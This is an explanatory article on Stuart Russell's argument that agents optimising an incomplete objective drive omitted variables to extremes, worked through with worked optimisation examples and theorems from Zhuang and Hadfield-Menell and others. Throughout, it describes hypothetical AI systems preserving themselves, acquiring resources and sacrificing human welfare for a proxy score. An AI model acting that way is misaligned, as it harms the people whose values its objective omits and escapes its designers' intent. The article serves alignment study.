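# Why more capable goal-directed agents tend to push variables their designers left out to extreme values

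## Russell's claim and the terms it uses

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by choosing the action that scores best on a numerical goal. The goal leaves out some features of the world that these actions can change. In 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a system which pursues such a goal well will often push the missing features to extreme values. A more capable system can push them further. If people care about one of those features, the result can be very bad for them. The argument concerns one part of what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is the problem of building machines whose goals match what people want.

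### The exchange on Edge.org

Russell made the argument in a comment on *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss each other's essays. Lanier held that the fear of machines taking over the world re-creates old religious ideas in a technical setting and draws attention away from practical harms, such as the treatment of human translators whose unpaid work feeds translation software. He asked readers to imagine cheap 3-D printed drones that kill people. He argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm direct the drones, because the danger comes from the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world.

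Other contributors criticised the case for worry more directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied to three of them in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The physicist Lee Smolin found nothing in the case but an extrapolation from Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why intelligent robots would want to depose their masters, since being smart is different from wanting something. The writer Kevin Kelly did not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable.

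Russell's comment, which appeared after MIRI's reply, agreed with the sceptics that arguments from Moore's law, or from a spontaneous emergence of consciousness and evil intent, are unconvincing. He was worried instead about the ability to make high-quality decisions. "Quality" here means the expected utility of the outcome, and the utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) presumably comes from a human designer. Pinker's point that intelligence does not supply goals is close to a premise of this argument. If Pinker is right, a very intelligent system can pursue a badly chosen goal very effectively.

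Russell then named two difficulties. The utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its task. More generally, he wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only a smaller number *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for and not what they want. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded, reprinted the passage as a description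 of its own position.

### Objectives, variables and limits

A variable is any feature of a situation that can take different values, such as a temperature, a price, or the number of hours someone sleeps. An objective is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and an agent with that objective tries to make the score as high as possible.

Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to plan its drivers' days. The program sets four variables: the hours each driver spends driving, the hours left for rest, the speed of the van, and the bay where the van parks overnight. The firm sets the program to maximise the number of parcels its drivers deliver per day. Suppose for now that this number depends only on driving hours and speed. In Russell's notation, *n* is 4 and *k* is 2. Rest and the parking bay are omitted variables, meaning features of the world that the agent can affect but that do not appear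 in its objective.

Parcels per day is also a proxy objective, meaning an objective that the agent actually has but that captures only part of what the designer wants. Someone may have written it down, or the agent may have learned it in training. The firm presumably also wants healthy drivers who will still be working there next year, but it wrote down only the part that was easy to count. In his comment, Russell assumed a designer who specifies the function by hand, but the argument has the same form for a learned objective, provided that training leaves the system with one.

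The feasible set contains all the outcomes the agent could bring about, given physics, its resources and its abilities. The limits on this set are called constraints. For example, driving and rest must add up to 24 hours a day, and the van has a top speed. Some constraints, such as the length of the day, hold whether or not anyone writes them down, while others, such as a rule that vans obey the speed limit, hold because a designer states them. An extreme value is one at or near the limit of what is feasible, or far outside the range that people see in ordinary conditions. Zero hours of rest is extreme in both senses.

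This leaves the word "unconstrained" in Russell's sentence, which is easy to misread. In the mathematics of optimisation it concerns limits and nothing else. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) gives the usual convention: a problem may come with a constraint set, the set of choices open to the optimiser, and a problem that comes without one counts as unconstrained. In that sense driving hours are unconstrained if the firm sets no maximum shift, even though the firm's objective depends on them directly. Russell meant something else. His "remaining" variables are the ones outside the *k* on which the objective depends, so for him an unconstrained variable is one that is absent from the objective. A casual reader might also take the word to mean a variable that can go anywhere because nobody minds where it goes. The delivery firm has examples of each:

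| Variable | In the objective? | Has the firm stated a limit? | Do people care about its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Van speed | Yes | Yes, the legal limit | Yes |
| Rest | No | No | Yes |
| Parking bay | No | No | No |

Russell's problem arises only when a variable is missing from the objective and matters to people. In this example, that variable is rest. The program could also send every van to the furthest bay in the yard, but that would not be a problem, because nobody minds which bay a van uses.

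A stated limit changes the outcome without putting the variable into the objective. If the firm requires at least 11 hours of rest for every driver, the best-scoring plan gives each driver exactly 11 hours of rest and 13 of driving, so rest still goes to its limit, but the limit is one the firm chose. The firm could instead subtract points for tired drivers, which would make rest part of the objective. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* notes that modellers can often simplify constraints by adjusting the objective this way.

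The program changes rest because the 24-hour day ties each hour of rest to an hour of driving. Leaving rest out would not be enough on its own. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that a linear map from a space with more dimensions to one with fewer must remove at least one direction, and that movement along a removed direction leaves the output unchanged. Keeping only driving hours and speed from the list of four variables is such a map, and it removes rest and the parking bay. If the program could change rest while everything else stayed fixed, every amount of rest would score the same, so the program would have no reason to change it.

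### The argument in five steps

Russell's sentence compresses several claims, and they can fail separately. Written out, with the part about capability that he added a few lines later, they are:

1. The objective leaves something out. It depends on some of the variables the agent can affect and not on others.
2. The omitted variable trades off against something in the objective. A trade-off is a link through which changing one variable makes a higher value of another possible. Less rest makes more driving possible.
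3. The agent optimises hard. It does not stop at a plan that delivers enough parcels, and it will give up an hour of rest for a single extra parcel.
4. Greater capability widens what the agent can trade. Capability means how many options an agent can find and carry out, and how reliably it picks the one that scores highest.
5. The extreme result is bad for people.

Objectives leave things out because nobody can list everything they care about. In another essay for Edge, Russell pointed out that AI researchers, like those in operations research, statistics and economics, took the utility function as given from outside their field and worked on better ways to maximise it. He therefore distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine with an excellent model of the world and an excellent search algorithm can still make choices that look stupid to any ordinary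 person if its utility function is wrong.

The argument depends more on the trade-off. For the delivery program, the trade-off is simple arithmetic but covers only a few variables, because the program can trade away drivers' rest but not the local water supply. Russell's second difficulty, about resources, makes the argument general. MIRI gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Pi has nothing to do with human welfare, yet the best way to get more digits is to turn all available resources into computing equipment. People need land, energy and materials for nearly everything they value, so an agent that can get hold of these faces a trade-off between its objective and nearly everything people value, whatever the objective is. The breadth of the problem therefore depends on capability, since an agent that cannot get these resources faces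 far fewer trade-offs.

Optimising hard is different from being capable. Suppose the program could rewrite employment contracts and hire drivers in other countries, but the firm had set it to stop looking for improvements once it reached 200 parcels a day. If ordinary schedules already deliver 200, the program has no need to reduce anyone's rest. Conversely, a program that searches for the very best plan but can move shifts by at most an hour either way will take only one hour of rest from each driver. Russell's argument requires both hard optimisation and a wide range of available actions. Together they produce solutions at the extremes of what is possible, which some writers on AI safety call edge instantiation.

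An agent's reach also affects whether anyone can undo the damage it does. The firm can correct the shift-moving program after a week of complaints. Russell was concerned about what he called a highly capable decision maker, connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, which could have an irreversible effect on humanity. This also partly answers Lanier, since a system with those connections already has many actuators within reach. In remarks that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published later, Russell again said the risk lay in unpredictability and possible irreversibility when the optimisation process is more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

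An extreme value can be harmless or even welcome, so the claim that the extreme result is bad needs its own argument. If the firm had set its program to burn as little fuel as possible, driving hours would have fallen to zero and rest would have risen to its maximum. Drivers on a fixed salary might be happy with this. Whether harm follows depends on which extreme the trade-off pushes the variable towards, and on whether people want it there.

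### How much "often" claims

Russell wrote that the system will "often" set the variables to extreme values and that the solution "may" be undesirable. His claim describes a conditional tendency. A universal version would be false, because no parking bay makes a higher delivery count possible. In any real firm, the program would also leave drivers some rest, since exhausted drivers crash vans and miss addresses, but only as much as delivering the parcels requires.

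In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Stuart Armstrong quotes Russell's sentence and says it is not immediately obvious that it is true. He thinks it probably holds when maximising or minimising a variable in the objective pushes that variable to values it would not reach naturally. He suggests it may not hold when the variables in the objective need only reach certain plausible values. His doubt concerns how hard the agent optimises, since an agent that can fully satisfy its objective with ordinary values has much less reason to disturb anything else.

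In his comment, Russell required only a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility, not a proof. By that standard, a reader can accept the claim without knowing how frequent "often" is. In the further essay for Edge, he acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand how far improving a machine's decision-making may increase the risk from small errors in its values. The 2014 sentence is consistent with the harm from a small omission growing either slightly or greatly as the agent improves.

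## How an omitted variable gets pushed to a limit

The delivery program cuts its drivers' rest because rest takes up hours that could be spent driving. An omitted variable can also help supply something the objective depends on, which gives the agent a reason to raise it. In both cases, a standard result from calculus shows which way an optimiser will move the variable and where it will stop.

### The slope of the best attainable score

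Let x be a variable in the objective, y an omitted one, and f(x) the score. A constraint, g(x, y) ≤ 0, links x and y. For the delivery firm, with the van's speed held fixed, x is hours of driving, y is hours of rest, and the constraint is x + y − 24 ≤ 0. If a driver delivers 20 parcels an hour, then f(x) = 20x.

One can split the agent's choice into two stages. The first finds the best x that the constraint allows at each value of y, and the resulting score is V(y). The second picks the y with the highest V(y), so the slope of V determines which way the agent pushes y. For the driver, V(y) = 20(24 − y), which gives 320 parcels with eight hours of rest and 480 with none.

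The slope follows in three steps when the constraint binds, meaning that the best plan uses up all the room the constraint allows.

1. At the best x, a little more x would raise the score by f′(x) and would need ∂g/∂x of extra room. The ratio of these is λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best score would rise for each extra unit of room. So f′(x) = λ·∂g/∂x.
2. When y changes, x has to change with it to keep g at zero. So (∂g/∂x)·(dx/dy) + ∂g/∂y = 0.
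3. The score depends on y only through x. So dV/dy = f′(x)·(dx/dy), and substituting from the two lines above gives dV/dy = −λ·∂g/∂y.

Economists call this the envelope theorem. *The Envelope Theorem*, a one-page lecture note, derives it for this case, where y appears in the constraint but not in the objective. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, proves it for any number of variables and constraints. His proof assumes that f and g have continuous derivatives, that each value of y gives a single best x, that this x changes smoothly with y, and that no constraint duplicates another near the solution. For the driver, λ is 20 and ∂g/∂y is 1, so each extra hour of rest means 20 fewer parcels.

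In Osborne's economic examples, y is something like a price, which the chooser has to take as given. Russell's agent can set y itself, so it will move y in whichever direction improves its objective. If the slope is negative at every value of y, lowering y always helps, so the agent will push y to the lowest value it can reach. Osborne points out that extra room cannot make the best option worse, so λ is never negative, and the sign of the slope depends on whether y uses up room or creates it.

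### The airport car

Stuart Armstrong illustrates Russell's sentence with a car whose only instruction is to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out the speed limit, the traffic rules and the passenger's survival. Suppose the airport is 30 km away and the car can reach 240 km/h.

Speed does not appear in that objective. A car that sets off at once and drives at a steady 60 km/h scores the same as one that waits 15 minutes before leaving and then drives at 120 km/h, because both arrive after half an hour. Speed matters only through a constraint: at v km/h, the trip cannot take less than 1,800/v minutes. (Substituting 1,800/v for the travel time would write speed into the objective, as the parcel count did for the van. *What Is Optimization?*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same move with a can of fixed volume, by solving for its height in terms of its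 radius, but warns that the technique works only in special circumstances. Speed still has no value of its own here, since for a given arrival time every speed scores the same.)

| Speed | Trip time | Time saved by one more km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 30 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| 120 km/h | 15 minutes | about 7.5 seconds |
| 240 km/h | 7.5 minutes | about 1.9 seconds |

Extra speed shortens the trip at every point in the range. The slope never changes sign, so the car drives at 240 km/h.

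Tyre pressure also affects travel time, but a soft tyre drags and an over-inflated one loses grip, so the fastest pressure is somewhere in between. Suppose the trip takes 7.5 minutes at 2.5 bar, and half a bar more or less adds half a minute. The car then keeps its tyres at 2.5 bar, an ordinary pressure, even though the instruction didn't mention tyres. This is partly luck, because the car chooses the pressure only for its effect on travel time. If the fastest pressure shook the passenger badly, the car would still choose it. The best pressure may also depend on speed, in which case pushing speed to its limit would change the pressure too.

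The colour of the cabin has no link to travel time, so in the formula ∂g/∂y is zero and V is flat. As Osborne notes, a problem can have many maximisers, and here every colour is part of one. The objective doesn't favour repainting the cabin or keeping it as it is, so the outcome depends on incidental details of the software.

A link can also be absent at first and appear later. Suppose the tank holds 40 litres and the trip needs 6. The fuel constraint is then slack, meaning that the best plan leaves some fuel unused, so one litre more or less makes no difference and λ is zero. If the tank held only 5 litres, fuel would matter a great deal. *What Is Optimization?* warns that in a problem with many variables there is little hope of working out beforehand which constraints will bind. So a designer with a list of omitted variables may be unable to tell which ones the optimiser will have a reason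 to change.

### What the car will give up for a second

Driving at 240 km/h instead of 239 saves 1.9 seconds. Suppose the extra noise also wakes people who live along the road. If the objective counted each woken household as a tenth of a second of delay, the car would speed up only if that woke no more than 18 households. At a thousandth of a second each, the limit would be about 1,900. In general, when a unit of harm has weight w in the objective, a gain of Δf justifies up to Δf/w units of harm. That maximum grows without bound as w approaches zero. When w is zero, there is no maximum, and saving even a thousandth of a second justifies waking any number of people.

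The unlimited exchange rate applies only to things that don't affect the objective, directly or indirectly. A crash that wrecks the car stops it from arriving, so a car that plans well will avoid such crashes, and may drive below 240 km/h to do so. But it will count the crash only as a delay, and it will give no weight to a passenger's fatal heart attack that doesn't slow it down. The exchange rate therefore applies to whatever part of a harm doesn't affect the objective, and for many harms that part is most of what people care about.

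Diminishing returns don't keep the car below its top speed. Going from 60 to 120 km/h saves 15 minutes, while going from 120 to 240 saves only 7.5. A human driver would probably stop accelerating long before 240, because they also care about danger, fuel and fines, which at some point outweigh the shrinking gain. The car's objective counts only travel time, so any time saved is a reason to go faster. If it could reach 480 km/h, it would do so to save another 3.75 minutes.

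Diminishing returns do stop an optimiser if the gain falls all the way to zero. Suppose a barrier at the airport entrance stays shut until ten minutes after the car sets off. At 180 km/h the car reaches the barrier in exactly ten minutes, so driving faster gains nothing. Telling the car to arrive within 20 minutes, instead of as soon as possible, would similarly remove any gain from driving faster than 90 km/h. Even then, the objective in the barrier example does not favour 180 over 240 km/h, because both give the same arrival time.

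The other way to stop the car short of its limit is to add a penalty on speed to the objective. In Osborne's general formula, the slope becomes ∂f/∂y − λ·∂g/∂y, where ∂f/∂y is the direct effect of y on the score. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 7.5 seconds for every km/h of speed. At 120 km/h, going one km/h faster saves about 7.5 seconds, which the penalty cancels, so the car settles there. A penalty of one second per km/h would leave the car at 240 km/h, since even the last km/h saves nearly two seconds. *Nonlinear Programming*, a chapter from an operations research textbook, states the matching rule for a variable that cannot fall below zero. Its best value can be exactly zero if the score's slope there is negative. So including a variable in the objective keeps it away from its limits only if its weight is large enough to cancel the gain before the limit.

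### Corners

Many planning problems are linear, meaning that the score and all the constraints change at constant rates as the variables change. Shor's *Linear Programming* (2024) gives a small example about feeding people cheaply. One grain costs $0.60 a kilogram and supplies 4 units of protein. A second costs $0.35 and supplies 2. A person needs at least 15 units of protein a day, along with some starch and vitamins, which either grain supplies in excess if it supplies enough protein. Protein costs 15 cents a unit from the first grain and 17.5 cents from the second, so the cheapest diet is 3.75 kg of the first grain a day, at $2.25, and none of the second. If the first grain's price rose above $0.70 a kilogram, the cheapest diet would be 7.5 kg of the second and none of the first. A mixture is never cheaper than both single-grain diets. Variety in the diet is an omitted variable here, and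 even a tiny saving is enough to eliminate it.

The same thing happens in linear problems of any size. The feasible set of a linear problem has flat sides and corners. From any point that is not a corner, the agent can move a little way in two opposite directions without leaving the set. A linear score changes at a constant rate along that line, so it either rises in one of the two directions or stays level. The agent can therefore move along the line without lowering its score until a constraint blocks it. It can then repeat this along that constraint until it reaches a corner. *Solutions of Linear Programs*, a set of lecture notes, proves that a linear problem always has an optimal solution at a corner if a feasible solution exists and the score cannot rise forever.

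The proof also shows that if the constraints are m equations and no variable can go below zero, some optimal solution has at most m variables above zero. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, describes a 1947 test of the simplex method, his procedure for solving linear problems. The task was to find the cheapest adequate diet. The problem had nine equations and 77 unknowns, so at least 68 of the unknowns could be zero in an optimal diet.

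Dantzig later tried to plan his own meals this way. In the early 1950s, after his doctor advised him to lose weight, he entered data on more than 500 foods into a computer to find the diet that would make him feel fullest on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, because the data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next answer included two pounds of bran a day. When he capped the bran, the answer became two pounds of blackstrap molasses.

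This story is a reminiscence, told for laughs about forty years later, and the vinegar came from a mistake in the data. The bouillon cubes closely fit Russell's description. The objective didn't include salt, and nobody had set a limit on it because no human diner had ever needed one. Each salty cube improved the score by the same amount, so the number of cubes rose far beyond what a person would eat.

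When the score is curved, the best plan need not be at a corner. *Nonlinear Programming* describes a factory that can make at most 4 units of one product and 6 of another each week, with a further limit on the two combined. When profit is linear, the best plan is at a corner, with 2 units of the first product and 6 of the second. The chapter then considers two curved profit functions that each rise to a peak and then fall. One peaks at 7 units of each product, which the factory cannot make, so the best plan is on the edge of the feasible set, partway between two corners. The other peaks at 3 units of each, which the factory can make, so the best plan is well inside all the limits. With increasing returns, the score curves upwards and the best plan is at a corner again, because *Solutions of Linear Programs* extends its result to any score of that shape.

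A curved objective protects an omitted variable less than this may suggest. The score does not include y, so it cannot peak at a middling value of y. The constraint can still produce a middling value, as with tyre pressure, and so can a peak or plateau in f that the agent reaches before it has used y up. If the depot has only 200 parcels to deliver, ten hours of driving are enough, and the program has no reason to cut the driver's rest below 14 hours. But if parcels merely become harder to deliver as the day goes on, each extra hour adds fewer deliveries but still some, so the program will take even the last hour of rest.

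### Shared resources

Steady links are likely to be common, because most of what people value draws on the same few resources. Suppose the driver's day includes rest, meals, phone calls home and conversations with customers. They all take time from the same 24 hours, so each has the same negative slope. The program therefore cuts them all to the minimum, even if the designer didn't make a separate mistake about each one.

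Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model this with an agent acting on a universe divided into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state, and it is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. In each region the agent can take actions that consume or produce resources, and it can use those resources in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a sequence of actions a "cheap lunch" if it recovers the resources it uses, as when an agent uses energy to build solar panels that later return that energy.

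They prove that if a plan leaves an indifferent region unexploited, and a cheap lunch is available there using resources the plan has left idle, the agent can add the cheap lunch and do at least as well. Extra resources never remove an option, so the best plan with them cannot be worse than the best plan without them. This reasoning needs no calculus, so it still holds when choices come in lumps, such as buying a whole van, and Osborne's assumption of smooth change fails.

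But "at least as well" allows for a tie. The agent has a reason to exploit the region only if its best plan includes something it cannot do without the extra resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the physicist Frank Tipler's view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. In the terms used above, Tipler expects λ to be zero. That would be correct for an objective that takes few resources to satisfy, but not for one like computing digits of pi, where more resources always help. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their independent regions are not entirely realistic, since physical space has no such boundaries.

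The model treats resources as a pool that only grows or shrinks, but real options are often harder to compare. For example, one plan might give an agent more money but less legal freedom. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He concludes that the claim contains at least an element of truth but may have limited predictive use, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. The same difficulty affects predictions about omitted variables. It is easy to predict that an agent short of energy will want more of it, but much harder to predict which way it will push a country's laws or a city's population, since either direction might help, depending on the objective.

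### When "often" is justified

With several constraints, the slope for an omitted variable is the sum of −λ·∂g/∂y over all of them, so that the seconds a car gains from speed and the delays it expects from crashes both count. An omitted variable will end up at a limit if the following conditions hold:

- The agent can move the variable all the way to that limit.
- The total slope has the same sign across the whole range, and does not fall to zero before the limit.
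- The agent keeps improving its plan until no better one is available.

These conditions are sufficient, but the second is stronger than necessary. The agent will also choose an end of the range if the best attainable score dips in the middle and rises towards both ends. A variable can also be extreme without reaching a limit. If the fastest tyre pressure had been three times the normal one, the car would have chosen a pressure far outside the ordinary range but too low to burst the tyre.

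Whether omitted variables are often pushed to extremes depends on how many of them meet these conditions. The claim is well supported where one scarce resource limits the objective and the omitted variables compete for it. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have proved theorems for this kind of situation. The claim is weak where the objective is easy to satisfy in full, or where values in the middle of the omitted variables' ordinary range serve it best. We can't use the calculus to work out how often this happens in the world at large, because that depends on which resources are scarce for a given agent and what else uses them.

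## A formal model of an objective that leaves things out

When everything people value draws on one scarce resource, a thorough optimiser will provably run down whatever its objective omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) build a simple model of this situation and ask when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. They treat it as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose incentives differ. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, linked their result to Russell's 2014 comment.

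### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. The model has five parts:

- People's utility, U(s), depends on all L attributes and rises whenever any of them rises.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so raising an attribute uses up room and lowering one frees it.
- Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
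- The proxy objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it rises with each of those J.
- The agent changes the state gradually, and in the long run its score approaches the highest score that the constraint allows.

All three functions are continuous, so small changes in the state produce small changes in utility, room and the agent's score. L differs slightly from Russell's *n* because it counts only the things people care about, which would exclude the delivery firm's parking bay.

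The model also implies that omitted variables move down. It assumes that people want more of every attribute, and an agent with limited resources always has a reason to reduce the omitted ones. The model therefore doesn't cover cases like the fuel-saving program that gave drivers more rest.

### Theorem 1

Suppose the agent's optimisation settles at some final state s*. Theorem 1 states that every attribute missing from the proxy is then at its floor. The proof is short:

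1. Suppose instead that some omitted attribute k is above its floor in s*.
2. The agent could lower k slightly. The proxy does not depend on k, so the score stays the same, and some room becomes free.
3. The agent could use that room to raise one of the attributes in the proxy, which raises the score.
4. So s* did not have the highest attainable score, which contradicts the assumption that the agent optimises completely.

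The third step requires a proxy that never stops rising, so the proof does not cover a case like the depot with only 200 parcels to deliver.

These steps don't use people's utility, so Theorem 1 shows that omitted attributes go to an extreme, but not that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state may even be optimal.

### A platform that ranks posts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and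 engagement alone. In their plot of the result, utility rises, levels off and then drops, and it ends below its starting value whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The numbers in the following table are illustrative and do not come from their plot. In this example, the floor is zero and the platform starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
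|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 3 each | 6.4 each | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 6 each | 3.7 each | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table, while utility peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting value. The squares in the constraint cause this. At the start, raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of room, which the agent can get by lowering well-being from 7 to about 6.8. Near the end, lowering well-being from 1 to 0.9 frees only 0.19 units, which raises revenue by less than 0.014. People would refuse that trade, but the agent accepts it because its objective gives well-being no weight.

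Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly how much utility people gain when one more unit of room goes to that attribute. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so moving room from well-being to revenue helps people. When every attribute is at 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and no small transfer helps, so this is the best state the constraint allows. Past that point, the omitted attributes have the higher sensitivity, and each further transfer away from them does harm.

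The early rise in utility therefore depends on the starting point. A platform that began with every attribute at 5 would lose utility from the first step. One that began with every attribute at 2 could at first raise some attributes without lowering others. Its utility would end at 14.1, up from 8, even though diversity and well-being would still end at zero.

### How bad it can get

With a floor of zero, utility in this example cannot end below 14.1. An arbitrarily bad outcome requires much lower floors, and Theorem 2 gives the conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation u-costly if it eventually takes utility down to u or below. Suppose that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Then, for any u, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, optimisation is u-costly if the attribute's floor is low enough. Conversely, if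 the sets are not all compact, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

A compact set contains its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Continuity already ensures that the set of acceptable outcomes contains its boundary, so the remaining condition is that all these outcomes fit inside a finite box. Any state of the world far enough away in any direction is therefore either impossible or unacceptable.

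The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. A state is acceptable if its utility is at least u. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute, provided the floor is low enough, and use the room to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher than every acceptable state. An agent whose score keeps approaching the maximum must eventually pass the best acceptable score and stay above it, and from then on every state it visits is unacceptable. The proof does not depend on the agent's algorithm or route.

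A case where compactness fails shows why the condition matters. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is their sum, and their sum cannot exceed 10. An agent that maximises the first attribute might push the second to minus a million, which would let the first reach 1,000,010 and leave utility at 10. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, so the agent can keep making this trade forever. Even when the second attribute is as extreme as its floor allows, people lose nothing, because they value the two attributes at exactly the rate at which the constraint exchanges them.

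Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it falls towards zero.
- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always uses at least some fixed amount of room.

As the agent moves room from the omitted attributes to those in its proxy, the sensitivity of the proxy attributes falls towards zero. The sensitivity of the omitted attributes does not decrease, because those attributes are falling. Eventually each transfer harms people more than it benefits them, by at least a fixed margin, and the losses add up without limit.

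The recommendation example does not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write in a caption that it does. Its constraint is a sum of squares, which rises with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero. A well-being of −5 would therefore count as much toward the limit as one of +5. The agent would stop lowering well-being at zero even without a floor, and the loss would stay finite.

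A small change to the constraint does meet the conditions. Suppose revenue and well-being share 110 units of room. A positive level s uses s² + s units, and every unit below zero frees one more unit. Utility is still the sum, and the agent maximises revenue alone. These numbers, too, are an added illustration:

| Floor on well-being | Final revenue | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −22 | 11 | −11 |
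| −100 | 14 | −86 |
| −9,790 | 99 | −9,691 |

From the third row to the fourth, the agent gains 85 units of revenue while well-being falls by 9,690 units. The theorem does not determine how low the floors are in practice, which is an empirical question. A system that only ranks posts can presumably do far less damage to any attribute than one that controls a power grid.

### How far the assumptions hold

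The model puts every attribute under one constraint, so lowering any of them always lets the others rise. But many things people value also support each other. Suppose unhappy users leave the platform, so that revenue can never exceed twice the level of well-being. If the squares of the two must add up to at most 100, an agent that maximises revenue stops with revenue at 8.9 and well-being at 4.5, because lowering well-being further would reduce revenue. The agent protects well-being only as far as revenue depends on it, but well-being stays well above its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this case by assuming that C rises with every attribute.

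The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on whether the agent faces trade-offs from the start. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people who make all the easy improvements as they find them will usually be at a Pareto optimum already, a state where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Optimising a proxy from there, it argues, will harm all their other goals. "All" is too strong for a single step, since the agent can reduce well-being and leave diversity alone. But at least one goal must suffer, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model every omitted attribute eventually reaches its floor. An agent that starts with room to spare can do some good first. On the platform that begins with every attribute at 2, it can raise revenue and engagement to about 6.8 each before it needs to reduce diversity or well-being, and utility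 rises from 8 to about 17.6.

The theorems also assume that the agent optimises to the end. In the recommendation example, utility is back at its starting value of 16 when the proxy reaches 14, which is 99 per cent of its maximum, so the whole net loss comes from the last one per cent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which uses a different model, also finds that a proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Shah called Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work a nice formalisation, but in the same issue of the newsletter he wrote that he does not much like the picture of AI risk as a utility maximiser with the wrong reward function, which he thought was probably a minority view. If he is right that real systems are unlikely to maximise in this way, the theorems describe a limit that those systems may not approach.

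Finally, the constraint in the model never loosens, whereas technology often lets people have more of everything. Suppose the limit on the sum of squares rises from 100 to 400. The agent then ends with revenue and engagement at 14.1 each and utility at 28.3, which is higher than the best state under the old limit but below the 40 possible under the new one. Diversity and well-being are still at zero, because Theorem 1 applies to the new constraint too. Growth helps people here because utility is a plain sum, in which revenue can replace well-being unit for unit. If people needed some minimum of well-being before anything else was of use to them, this kind of growth would not help.

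### Objectives that count everything

Most real proxies do not ignore whole categories of value so completely. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research, each related to what people care about but not the whole of it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but too narrow in the proxies it considers. A proxy can respond to every attribute people care about and still be simpler than what they want.

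Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In one of their examples, an agent runs a restaurant and counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some proxies of this type, the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that when the attributes are bounded, strong optimisation of some proxy of this type will bring utility to a given level or below if and only if some Pareto optimum has utility that low.

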